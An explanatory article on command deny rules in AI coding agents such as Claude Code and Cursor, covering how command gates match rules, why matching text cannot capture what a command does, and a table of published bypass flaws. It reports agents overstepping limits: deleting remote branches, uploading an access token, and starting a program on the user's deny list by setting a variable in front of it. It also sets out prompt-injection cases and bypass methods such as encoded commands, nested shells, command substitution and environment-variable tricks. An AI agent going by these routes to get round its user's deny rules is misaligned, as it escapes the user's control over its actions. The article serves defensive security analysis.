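# Flaws in the command deny rules of AI coding tools, and why timely updates matter

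## How a coding agent decides which commands may run

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs shell commands to develop software. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts the programs it names, so an agent with shell access can do nearly anything its user can do on that machine, including running tests, installing packages, deleting directories and sending files to an outside server. Many of these tools therefore let the user write deny rules, which are patterns that specify the commands or files the tool must block the agent from using.

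Deny rules sometimes fail, either because the user left a command off the list or because a flaw in the tool lets a forbidden command through. The vendor can fix a flaw in the tool by releasing a new version, but users remain exposed until they install it.

### From the model's proposal to the shell

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the model's first step is to run the test suite. The model cannot run commands itself. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page for newcomers, explains that the model requests a tool and the tool carries out the action. Here the model produces a short structured request that names the shell tool, called Bash in Claude Code, and contains the command `npm test`. Claude Code, an ordinary program on the developer's machine, receives the request and decides what to do with it. The command gate is the part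 of the program that checks a proposed command against the rules before it runs.

Anthropic documents the check as a fixed sequence, in its guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code:

1. Hooks run. A hook is a script that the user has registered, and it can refuse the request. If it approves, the request still has to pass the next two steps.
2. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule. If it finds one, it refuses the command and asks nobody.
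3. It looks for a matching ask rule. If it finds one, the command needs explicit confirmation.
4. It applies the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. Some modes settle most requests at this point.
5. It looks for a matching allow rule. A match means the command runs without a question, as do commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only, such as listing a directory.
6. Whatever remains goes to the application's own approval routine, which in a terminal session means a prompt to the user.

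If no rules are set and every action is under manual review, the agent shows the developer the command `npm test` and asks before running it. The developer can accept it, refuse it, or accept it and ask not to see such prompts again. The last choice adds an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same project.

After a command is approved, the shell runs it without checking whether it is safe. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of deny lists in coding agents, therefore places the trust boundary at the command gate. An attacker may control anything before the gate, and any command the gate admits runs without further restriction unless the user has also turned on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running process.

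### Deny, ask and allow rules

A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without approval. Several rules can match the same command, so Anthropic specifies an order: deny, then ask, then allow. The first match in that order decides, however specific the other rules are. For example, if a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one of the service's harmless listing commands has no effect. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings also overrides an allow rule in the other.

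There are two ways to override a deny rule, and neither uses the allow list. A file pattern that begins with an exclamation mark can exempt some files from an earlier deny rule in the same settings file. On machines without company-managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a type of extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

Deny lists tend to be short. This one comes from the sample configuration for a company in Anthropic's *Example settings files*:

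```json
"deny": [
  "Bash(curl *)",
  "Read(./.env)",
  "Read(./secrets/**)"
]
```

The first line covers shell commands that begin with `curl`, a program that can fetch data from web addresses or send data to them. The second protects the project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and the third protects everything in a folder named `secrets`. Anthropic offers the file as an illustration, not a recommended baseline, but its length is realistic. The 1,709 lists that Chen and Lin collected from the code-hosting site GitHub average just under eight rules each.

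Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. If a user writes "never push to the main branch" in the conversation or in the project's instruction file, this affects what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code permits. With a deny rule, Claude Code refuses any command that the rule matches, even if the model is confused or influenced by someone else's text. This is the main advantage of deny rules over written instructions. Their weakness is that Claude Code can only refuse commands it recognises as matching a rule.

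Other tools settle conflicts between rules differently. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to its *Permissions*, so a narrow allow rule placed after a broad deny rule creates an exception. By default, OpenCode also allows shell commands without a prompt until the user adds a rule. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, and its rules govern which commands may run outside the sandbox. A user who moves a rule list from one tool to another and translates only the syntax may therefore get different protection.

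### Why the gate must expect hostile commands

Agents can do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or the model has goals of its own (which the company does not currently see in practice). Among the overeager behaviour in Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Deny rules suit such behaviour reasonably well. An overeager agent has no particular reason to phrase a command unusually, so a rule against the usual phrasing will often block it.

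Prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads, is a harder problem because an attacker can influence the wording of the commands. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions hidden in source files, READMEs, rule files that developers download to guide their agent, web pages the agent opens, and replies from connected services such as chat channels. These instructions need not look like an attack, and a polite note that some task must come first "for debugging purposes" can be enough.

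*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a real case of prompt injection in the public repository of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report, but it also contained an instruction for the project's own agent to run a shell command that would have exposed an access token. The instruction was in a comment that GitHub does not display to human readers.

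Such attacks seem to be rare on GitHub so far. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. Their count excludes instructions in plain view and anything outside GitHub. The attackers chose their targets with some care, aiming more than half of the attacks at agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated jobs. Those agents often hold valuable credentials.

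Published rates of how often models obey injected instructions vary widely. Liu and colleagues got success rates of 41% to 84% against 2025 versions of the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested a plain request to run a project's tests when one test file contained an injection. The attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex with the model GPT-5.4 and 11.8% of the time in OpenCode with the same model, so the program around the model evidently matters a good deal. The lowest of these rates comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts switched off, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode. These tests used different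 attacks and tasks, so they do not show a trend, but they do suggest that a tool vendor cannot count on the model to refuse every time.

Another reason to design the gate cautiously is that an attacker may know the full deny list. Chen and Lin assume this, and it is plausible because teams often commit the list to the same public repository as their code.

### Auto-run modes and approval fatigue

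A command that no deny rule matches is still supposed to need a person's approval, but that person is often absent or not paying close attention.

An auto-run mode is a setting under which commands run without a person approving each one. The most permissive of Claude Code's several auto-run modes, `bypassPermissions`, skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments. A newer one, auto mode, uses classifier review, in which a second model judges the proposed action in place of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began to make it the default in August. According to *Permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Deny rules apply in all of these modes, including `bypassPermissions`.

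People turn to auto-run modes because permission prompts wear them out. After too many requests, they develop approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without paying close attention. Researchers usually cite Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode, which says users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and should be approved. The same August article from Anthropic describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were working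 on a project that was not theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with a classifier, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to people protecting their own machines, but these caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Surprisingly, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign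 of trust, since it may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

Many users have gone further and turned off approval prompts entirely. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* use an instructor's own settings as an example. One allow rule approves every shell command, and about 20 deny rules guard against well-known disasters. The instructor keeps copies of everything important elsewhere and tells students not to start with these settings.

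In that setup, only the deny list can block a command. Chen and Lin argue more generally that if users approve nearly everything, the ask step becomes a second allow list, which leaves the blocking to the deny list. Their argument fits `bypassPermissions` best and auto mode less well, since in auto mode a classifier still examines many of the commands that no rule has settled. Even so, Anthropic warns on its permission modes page that auto mode can lose track of a restriction the user stated in conversation, and it recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs "a hard guarantee". On its permission rules page, however, it warns that a rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Both pieces of advice are defensible, but a user who reads only the first will expect too much of deny rules.

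### What a bypass requires, and how vendors record one

A bypass is an action that a rule was meant to stop but that the command gate lets through. For an attacker to exploit one, three things usually have to happen: hostile content reaches the agent, the model follows it, and the gate admits the resulting command. A flaw in the gate is therefore not a break-in by itself, and someone who runs a flawed version on trusted code may never be harmed by it. But a bypass can also happen without hostile content. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, and an agent that is only trying to finish its task could stumble on a phrasing the rule does not cover.

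Public records of flaws in the tools themselves use four terms. An advisory is a published notice that describes a flaw and lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a single software vulnerability. For example, Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-65099, a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project file run code before the developer saw the trust dialog. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates severity from 0 to 10, using standard criteria such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much harm would follow. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) class names the type of mistake behind a flaw. CWE-184, for instance, covers incomplete lists of forbidden inputs.

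## Why matching command text cannot fully describe an action

A deny rule checks the text of a command, but the person who writes the rule usually cares about what the command would do. Text and effect don't correspond exactly, because many commands can have the same effect and because an effect can depend on things the text doesn't show, such as the contents of a script. Chen and Lin formalize this observation in definitions precise enough to determine when a deny list is complete.

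### What it means to block an action completely

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a predicate, a function that returns true or false. Its input is a command together with its arguments, the words that follow the command's name:

*r* : *C* × *A*ⁿ → {true, false}

Here *C* is the set of available commands, *A* is the set of possible argument strings and *n* is the number of arguments. The rule blocks a command when it returns true. A deny list is a set of rules that blocks a command when at least one of the rules does. The definition doesn't depend on how a tool computes the answer, so it covers both Codex's prefix matching and OpenCode's wildcard patterns.

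An operation is a change in the state of the system, *o* : *S* → *S*. A command performs the operation if it takes the machine from state *s* to state *o*(*s*). Deleting a file is an operation. Reading one is too, even though the file doesn't change, because Chen and Lin count the text that appears on the terminal as part of the state. Only the result matters, so two commands that work differently inside can perform the same operation.

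The two definitions together give three possible relations between a deny list and an operation:

- The list blocks the operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it.
- It fully blocks the operation if it blocks every command that performs it on that machine, whatever the arguments.
- It incompletely blocks the operation if it blocks at least one such command and lets at least one other through.

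(The paper's printed formula for "fully blocks" contains a stray negation that reverses its meaning. Its prose has the definition right.)

Suppose a machine has exactly three commands that can print a file, all invented for this example: `peek` prints the whole file, `leaf` prints it one screen at a time, and `tally` prints it with numbered lines. A developer wants to keep the agent from seeing `secrets.txt` and writes two deny rules, `peek *secrets*` and `leaf *secrets*`, where the asterisk stands for any text.

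| Proposed command | Prints `secrets.txt`? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| `peek secrets.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `leaf secrets.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `tally secrets.txt` | Yes | No |
| `peek notes.txt` | No | No |

The list does not fully block printing `secrets.txt`, because `tally` can still print it. The matcher classified all four commands correctly, and `tally` has no vulnerability, since it numbers lines as its designers intended.

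A third rule, `tally *secrets*`, would complete the list for this machine as it now stands, as long as every command has to spell out the file's name. If the developer then installs a package that includes a fourth command for printing files, the list becomes incomplete again, although neither the list nor the coding agent has changed.

### Four causes of failure

Chen and Lin argue that a deny list fails "even when it is implemented and matched flawlessly". Real gates also contain programming errors. Of the four causes below, only the incomplete list would remain if the gate had no such errors. The other three are defects in the tool that its vendor can in principle repair.

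An incomplete list names some ways of doing a thing and omits others, as in the example. Updating the tool does not fix this. A vendor can extend the lists it ships, but the rules in a user's settings file stay as the user wrote them. Sometimes the rule's author has never heard of the missing command. In other cases the author knows the command but leaves it out because the agent needs it, and Python is the clearest example. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that agents used to change something, and `python3` and `python` made up 21.2% of them. A Python script can delete files, read passwords or contact a server, and the command that starts it may show only the script's name. A rule against Python would stop much of the agent's ordinary work, but without one the agent can use a script to do most of what the other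 rules forbid.

An interpretation mismatch arises when the gate and the shell read the same text as different commands. The gate parses a command to apply the rules, then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the gate treats a certain character as part of an argument but the shell treats it as a separator between two commands, the shell will run two commands after the gate has checked only one. *ParseGap* (2026) identifies this double parsing as a general weakness of coding agents.

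A patch can fix one mismatch, but the next may need its own patch. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces three flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands, to the same cause. Its allowlist check compared fixed text, but the meaning of that text depended on how the shell would split it into words, which program would actually start and which options would take effect. One of the three repairs required a new module because the existing code was written for a closed set of ways to run a program. Since all three flaws were in an allowlist, switching from deny rules to allow rules doesn't remove this problem.

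The more thorough remedy is to interpret the command only once. *ParseGap* proposes a design called ShellPlan, which translates a restricted subset of Bash into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then starts the programs directly from it, without a shell. The check and the execution therefore use the same interpretation of the command. However, the agent can use only the part of Bash that ShellPlan supports, and ShellPlan also requires a description of what each program's arguments may do.

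The third cause is that one object can have several names. A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another file, so a program can reach the same file by two paths. If a deny rule names one path and the permission check compares only the text, a request for the other path gets through. The usual fix is to find the file a path leads to before applying the rule. Claude Code does this for its own file tools. By design, a deny rule applies if either the requested path or the file it leads to matches, but an allow rule applies only if both do. Anthropic reports that version 2.1.268 fixed a gap in which a deny rule whose path went through a linked directory did not cover a file requested by its real location.

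A correct check can become outdated if someone redirects the link before the file is opened. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still leads to the same place. They can do this because they open the file themselves. When the agent runs a shell command, another program opens the file after the gate's check, so fixing the gate's path handling can't give the same assurance.

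Finally, a gate can fail open, meaning that it lets a command proceed when it can't complete its check, perhaps because the command is too long or convoluted to parse. A gate that refuses the command instead fails closed. Failing open is the simplest of the four causes to patch, since the vendor only has to change what happens when a check can't be completed. Claude Code takes a middle course for shell commands in its manual mode. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Its file tools are stricter and refuse a read or write when they can't determine where the path leads.

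A tool that refused every command it couldn't parse would block many that are complicated but harmless. *CARE* (2026), a proposed checker for shell commands, refuses an unparseable command immediately only if it contains words or symbols on a high-risk list. It sends other unparseable commands on to further checks. This is a sensible compromise, but the high-risk list is itself a deny list and, like any other, can be incomplete.

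### How Claude Code compares a command with a rule

Anthropic's guide to permission rules explains how Claude Code matches shell commands. Suppose the user has the deny rule `Bash(rm *)`, which covers the standard command for deleting files, and the model proposes `cd build && timeout 30 rm -rf tmp/`. This command enters the `build` folder and deletes the `tmp` folder inside it, stopping the deletion if it takes more than 30 seconds.

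1. Claude Code splits the text wherever a shell operator joins two commands. Here it splits at `&&` and gets `cd build` and `timeout 30 rm -rf tmp/`. It also looks for commands nested inside others, for example in the body of a loop.
2. It strips known wrappers, which are programs that do little except run another command. Removing `timeout 30` leaves `rm -rf tmp/`.
3. It compares the text of each part with the rule. Everything before the asterisk has to match as written, and the asterisk matches any text, including spaces. `rm -rf tmp/` fits `rm *`, so Claude Code refuses the whole command.

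Comparing a rule with only the start of the original text would have missed this deletion, because the command begins with `cd`. The first two steps undo ordinary variations like this. They treat deny rules and allow rules differently, so that Claude Code tends to block or ask when a match is uncertain. It blocks a compound command if any part is forbidden, but runs it without a prompt only if every part is acceptable. If a command begins by setting a variable for the program it runs, a deny rule still matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a short list that Anthropic considers safe.

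The procedure works only for variations that Claude Code recognises. Users can't add to its fixed list of wrappers, which omits some programs that also run whatever command follows them, such as `docker exec`. Anthropic warns that a broad allow rule for one of these programs approves any command placed after it. Spacing also matters, because `Bash(ls*)` matches the unrelated program `lsof`, while `Bash(ls *)` does not.

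After splitting and stripping a command, Claude Code still compares text. Anthropic says that a rule does not match the same program "invoked in a different form". But for PowerShell, a shell common on Windows, Claude Code translates common aliases into the full command name before comparing them. A rule against one name therefore covers the command's other names, but only the aliases that Claude Code knows.

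File rules have a similar limit. A rule against reading `.env` applies to Claude Code's file tools and to shell commands, such as `cat`, that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file. It does not apply to a Python script that opens the file, or to a search of a whole folder that doesn't name the file. Better path matching would not help in these cases, because the command doesn't contain the path.

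### Why patterns on arguments are fragile

Patterns that try to control a program's arguments are harder to get right than patterns that name the program. Anthropic's own example is this rule:

`Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`

The pattern is meant to restrict `curl` to GitHub. Anthropic lists four ways a command can reach GitHub without matching it, and some are harder to handle than others.

The command may use `https` instead of `http`, which a second rule could cover. It may put an option before the address, which a gate could handle by parsing `curl`'s arguments. It may keep the address in a shell variable, so the gate would have to expand the variable as the shell does. Or it may name a different site that forwards the request to GitHub. A better parser would not help with this last variation, because the other site's server sets the destination after `curl` has started, and the destination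 appears nowhere in the command text.

The example has another problem that Anthropic doesn't mention. Under the guide's wildcard rules, the space before a final asterisk is part of the pattern, so the rule, read literally, covers GitHub's front page but not the longer address of any particular project. If Anthropic can make a mistake like this in an example meant to illustrate fragile patterns, ordinary users will probably make similar ones.

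A missed match is a security problem in a deny rule but mostly a nuisance in an allow rule. If an allow rule misses a harmless GitHub request, the user typically sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule misses a request to a forbidden site, the request may go through.

As an alternative, Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs altogether and letting the agent fetch pages through a separate tool, WebFetch. WebFetch receives the requested address in its own field, so a WebFetch rule can check the host name without extracting the address from a line of shell code. But this check covers only requests made through WebFetch. The rule against `curl` is still an ordinary deny rule, and Anthropic advises combining it with the sandbox's list of permitted sites when the restriction must hold.

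### Older systems with the same problem

Security engineers knew about these difficulties long before coding agents existed. MITRE's entry on incomplete deny lists, *CWE-184*, dates from 2006. According to the entry, such lists often contain only the best-known dangerous inputs, and developers may use them as a quick fix instead of addressing the underlying cause. One of its examples is a web filter that removes the word "script" from user input but matches only the lower-case spelling.

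MITRE advises developers not to rely on a deny list alone and to add a mechanism that identifies acceptable input, such as an allow list. This addresses incompleteness, because a command missing from an allow list is blocked or triggers a prompt. But the tool still has to interpret each command correctly, as the OpenClaw flaws show. MITRE also notes that the causes can overlap. A list of dangerous characters may omit one that has a special meaning in only one shell, which is both a gap in the list and a difference between how the tool and the shell interpret the text.

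A closer parallel is `sudo`, a Unix program that lets selected users run commands with another account's privileges, often the administrator's. An administrator can let someone run everything except particular commands. A developer who approves every shell command for an agent and relies on a deny list for the exceptions has nearly the same arrangement. According to the manual for `sudo`'s rule file, in the June 2025 edition that Arch Linux publishes, excluding commands this way is generally not effective, and the restrictions are "advisory at best". A user can copy a forbidden program to a new name, or start it from inside a permitted one, such as a text editor.

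The `sudo` manual also warns about wildcards in arguments. `sudo` compares the arguments as one string, so an asterisk can match across several words. In the manual's example, a rule meant to let operators read certain log files also lets them read a protected file by adding its name to the command. The manual suggests a stricter pattern that forbids spaces, but this fixes only that rule, and the administrator still has to notice the mistake in every other one.

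An alternative to matching command text is to check what a program does as it runs. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes a tool called Janus that did this by intercepting system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file. Janus allowed or refused each call according to a policy. It had much better information than a command gate has, but Garfinkel and his colleagues still made several mistakes that resemble those in coding agents.

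Some of Janus's flaws came from duplicating the operating system's work. Janus kept its own record of which network protocol each connection used, but did not account for a system call that could make the record wrong. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and other people had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Janus also worked out for itself which file a path led to, and got some cases wrong. Using the operating system's own answer fixed both problems. For file paths, it also removed several hundred lines from the code that applied the policy. A command gate that parses shell text similarly duplicates the shell's work.

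Symbolic links were harder to handle, because a program could change a link between when Janus checked it and when the operating system used it. Garfinkel considers three restrictions in turn. If programs can't create links to protected files, the links that already exist remain. If they can't create or rename any links, they can still rename the folders that contain them. Refusing to open a file when the last part of its path is a link doesn't address links earlier in the path. He concludes that forbidding parts of the interface doesn't seem to solve the problem in general, and turns to methods that change how programs open files.

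He also found that denying a request can itself cause harm. Some programs start with administrator privileges and then send the operating system a request to remove them. If a security tool denies that request and the program doesn't check the result, the program keeps running with those privileges.

Despite the problems with Janus, enforcement by the operating system can still be better than matching text. Several of Garfinkel's repairs worked because they moved the decision closer to the operating system, where the actual file or connection is known. But intercepting system calls remains difficult. More than two decades later, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou found in *Clair Obscur* that existing interception tools could not reliably catch every call.

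### What deny rules do well

Chen and Lin conclude that a list that blocks only some of the ways to perform an operation "provides no effective protection". This is true against the attacker they assume, who knows the list and can choose the agent's commands. It is too strong a conclusion for accidents, because the agent then usually writes the ordinary command, which the list can still block.

Some evidence suggests that agents mostly use a small set of commands. *FACET* (2026) examined 1,270 successful runs by an AI agent on terminal tasks and found that the ten most common commands accounted for 88.4% of 39,136 shell command uses. A short list can therefore cover much of what an agent ordinarily does. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a default list of six patterns, including `rm -rf`, `sudo`, `git push` and `git reset --hard`. These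 are well-known commands, and each can do serious damage when an agent uses it by mistake.

The remaining commands vary widely, however. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) found more than 720 different Linux commands in 11,255 agent runs. Its tasks were meant to cover a wide range of terminal work, so a typical developer's agent will use fewer, but no one is likely to think of them all when writing a list. These studies count program names, not the exact wording of each command, so they can't show how often a rule such as `git push *` would match an agent's attempt to push code. `python3` is one of the three most common commands in *FACET*, so accidents inside scripts are also a realistic possibility.

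Chen and Lin's definitions may also overstate what a developer meant to block. Chen and Lin can't ask thousands of developers what they meant, so they assume that a developer who blocks one way of performing an operation wanted to block them all. This is reasonable for someone who has listed six commands for printing a file of passwords, and who presumably wants any other command that prints it blocked too. It is less convincing for someone who has denied `git push` only because the agent kept pushing unfinished work. That rule can serve its purpose and still count as incomplete. Chen and Lin's finding that 69.0% to 98.6% of lists are incomplete, depending on the operation, therefore measures how lists would fare against an adversary, not how often they fail to do what the developers who wrote them wanted.

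Deny rules can also serve as an alarm, which is the only use MITRE recommends for checks that detect forbidden inputs. If an agent correcting a spelling mistake tries to run `sudo`, the user can see from the refusal that something has gone wrong, even if the agent could have got around the rule.

A deny rule can also avoid the matching problem by naming a whole tool. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash` with no pattern removes the shell tool from the model's context. The user still needs separate rules for other tools that can run programs, such as PowerShell, and the agent can no longer use Bash to run the project's tests.

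## Published failures of command rules

Three of the four causes have made command rules fail in real coding agents: incomplete lists, interpretation mismatches and checks that the gate could not complete. The remaining cause, one object with several names, mainly affects file rules. The table lists seven published cases from four tools. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, Mistral Vibe is a coding agent from the French company Mistral, and Roo Code is an extension that adds an agent to an existing editor.

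| Case | Cause | Conditions | Severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's deny list, July 2025 | The list compared raw text and could not see commands inside scripts or nested shells | Auto-run mode with a deny list | No score published | None; Cursor retired the list in 1.3 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54131 | The gate missed a command nested inside an allowed one | Auto-run mode with an allow list; prompt injection | 6.4 (CVSS 3.x) | 1.3 |
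| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Some commands built into the shell ran without being on the allow list | Auto-run mode with an allow list; prompt injection | 7.2 (CVSS 4.0) | 2.3 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-58764 | An error in command parsing let a command skip the approval prompt | Untrusted content in the model's context | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) | 1.0.105 |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | The gate did not evaluate deny rules for overly complex commands and asked the user instead | A deny rule in place; a person or a setting that approves the command | "High" (the finder's own rating) | 2.1.90 reported, but the changelog does not confirm it |
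| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-109429 | The parser treated as plain text something that Bash later ran | A command that may run without a prompt | 8.8 | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code, CVE-2026-110202 | The gate and Bash interpreted the same text differently | Automatic approval of commands switched on | 8.8 | None; affects every version up to the last, 3.54.0 |

### Why allow-list flaws matter for deny rules

Only three of these cases involve deny rules directly: Cursor's deny list, the April 2026 fault in Claude Code and the Roo Code flaw. In the other four, a command ran without the human approval it should have needed. These four are still evidence about deny rules, because one parser can serve both allow and deny rules. In Roo Code, for example, a single parsing error lets an attacker get past "allowlist/denylist enforcement", according to *CVE-2026-63108* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE,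 Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Suppose a user allows the project's test command and denies file deletion with `rm`. The model proposes a line that looks like a test run but has a deletion nested inside it. The gate's parser fails to detect the deletion, so the gate checks only the test run against the rules. The allow rule matches and the deny rule doesn't, so the gate approves the line and the shell runs both the tests and the deletion.

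Some flaws affect only deny rules. If the model writes `rm` in an unusual way that the parser doesn't recognise, the deny rule misses it, but no allow rule matches it either, so a tool that relies on an allow list will stop and ask. A record of allow-list flaws therefore probably leaves out some ways to get past a deny list in the same tool.

The harm from a bypassed deny rule depends on how the tool handles commands that no rule matches. With manual approval, the user still gets a prompt before the command runs, but an auto-run mode that relies only on a deny list runs it immediately. That mode is also easier to attack than one that uses an allow list. The attacker only has to write the harmful command in a form the deny list doesn't cover, while getting past an allow list usually requires hiding the command behind an approved one.

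### Commands that the list or the gate left out

Cursor's deny list had several weaknesses. In mid-2025, Cursor's auto-run mode let an agent run commands without approval unless they were on a list that the user wrote. Cursor asked for permission before running a listed command, as an ask rule would. Even when the list worked perfectly, it therefore gave a weaker guarantee than a Claude Code deny rule, which refuses the command outright.

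Backslash Security, which sells security tools for AI-assisted development, describes four ways around Cursor's denylist in *The Denylist Delusion* (2025). The agent could encode a forbidden command, run it inside a second shell, save it in a script and run the script, or add punctuation that the shell removes before looking up the command's name. Backslash reported these to Cursor, which first replied that the user's list was at fault, arguing that the encoded and nested commands would not have run if users had also listed the shells.

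Cursor's reply has some merit for those two methods. A list that forbids `curl` but permits a program that can start `curl` is incomplete, and a longer list would have closed that gap. But forbidding every shell would also have blocked much legitimate work. Scripts are a harder problem. Backslash concedes that people want their scripts to run even when the scripts contain commands they wouldn't normally let an agent run, and no entry in the list could distinguish a developer's own build script from one the agent had just written.

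The argument fails completely for the added punctuation, which the shell discards. One command name therefore has an unlimited number of spellings, but Cursor compared the list with the text as the agent had written it. Adding one of the odd spellings to the list would have blocked only that spelling. Backslash presents as a theorem that, for every command on the list, infinitely many unlisted ones do the same thing. In Chen and Lin's terms, no finite list of exact texts could fully block any operation. Only Cursor could fix this, by processing the text as the shell does before comparing it with the list.

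Backslash calls the list "woefully inadequate, if not outright worthless", but grants that it might stop an agent that wasn't trying to get around it. The list did not reliably do even that. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that started a program on the user's deny list by setting a variable at the front of the command, which is a normal way to start that program. There was no sign of an attacker, and the user had listed the program only because the agent kept starting a server at inconvenient times.

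Cursor eventually told Backslash Security that it was retiring the deny list in version 1.3, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 29 July. Backslash later confirmed that Cursor had removed the feature. Users who had relied on the list lost a setting that protected them much less than it appeared to.

CVE-2026-22708 came from an omission in Cursor's own command check, so users could not have fixed it by editing their allow lists. *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that some shell built-ins could run in auto-run mode even though they weren't on the allow list. A built-in is a command that the shell runs itself, without starting a separate program. Some built-ins change environment variables, which are named settings that the shell passes to every program it starts, and many developer tools change their behavior based on these settings.

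An attack on this flaw has two stages. Hostile content first leads the agent to change a variable, which the gate permits without asking. Later the agent runs a familiar command that the user has approved, and the altered variable makes the command do something else. A person who read the second command would find nothing wrong with it, because the harmful change was already in the shell's settings. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, written for the firm Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) reports that the attack worked even when the allow list was empty. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

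Claude Code had a similar omission in its fixed list of wrappers, the programs that the gate strips from a command before comparing the rest with the rules. According to the entry for version 2.1.113 in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), deny rules now also match commands behind several common wrappers. Before that release in April 2026, a correct rule against a program could fail to block it when one of those wrappers came first, and the user had no way to see that Anthropic's list was too short.

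### Text that the gate and the shell interpreted differently

When Backslash published its findings on 21 July 2025, it advised Cursor users to switch to the allow list until the deny list was gone. The advice was reasonable, since an allow list at least stops commands that nobody anticipated. But eleven days later, NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025) recorded a way past the allow list too.

The cause was command substitution, a shell feature in which one command contains another. The shell runs the inner command first and puts its output into the outer one. Cursor approved the line if the outer command was on the allow list, so the inner one ran without approval. By default, Cursor required approval for every terminal command, so the flaw affected only users who had changed that setting. An attacker also needed prompt injection to make the agent write such a line. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131*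 (2025) rates the flaw's severity 6.4 out of 10, or medium. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, the release in which it also planned to retire the deny list.

After command substitution was fixed, the gate still parsed some other shell syntax incorrectly. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), from the AI security firm HiddenLayer, reports a second parsing flaw in Cursor's allow list, CVE-2025-62354. This flaw involved a different feature, which expands a short expression into several words. HiddenLayer lists the affected versions as 1.3.4 up to but not including 2.0, so someone who had updated promptly to get the first repair could have been running a version with the second flaw.

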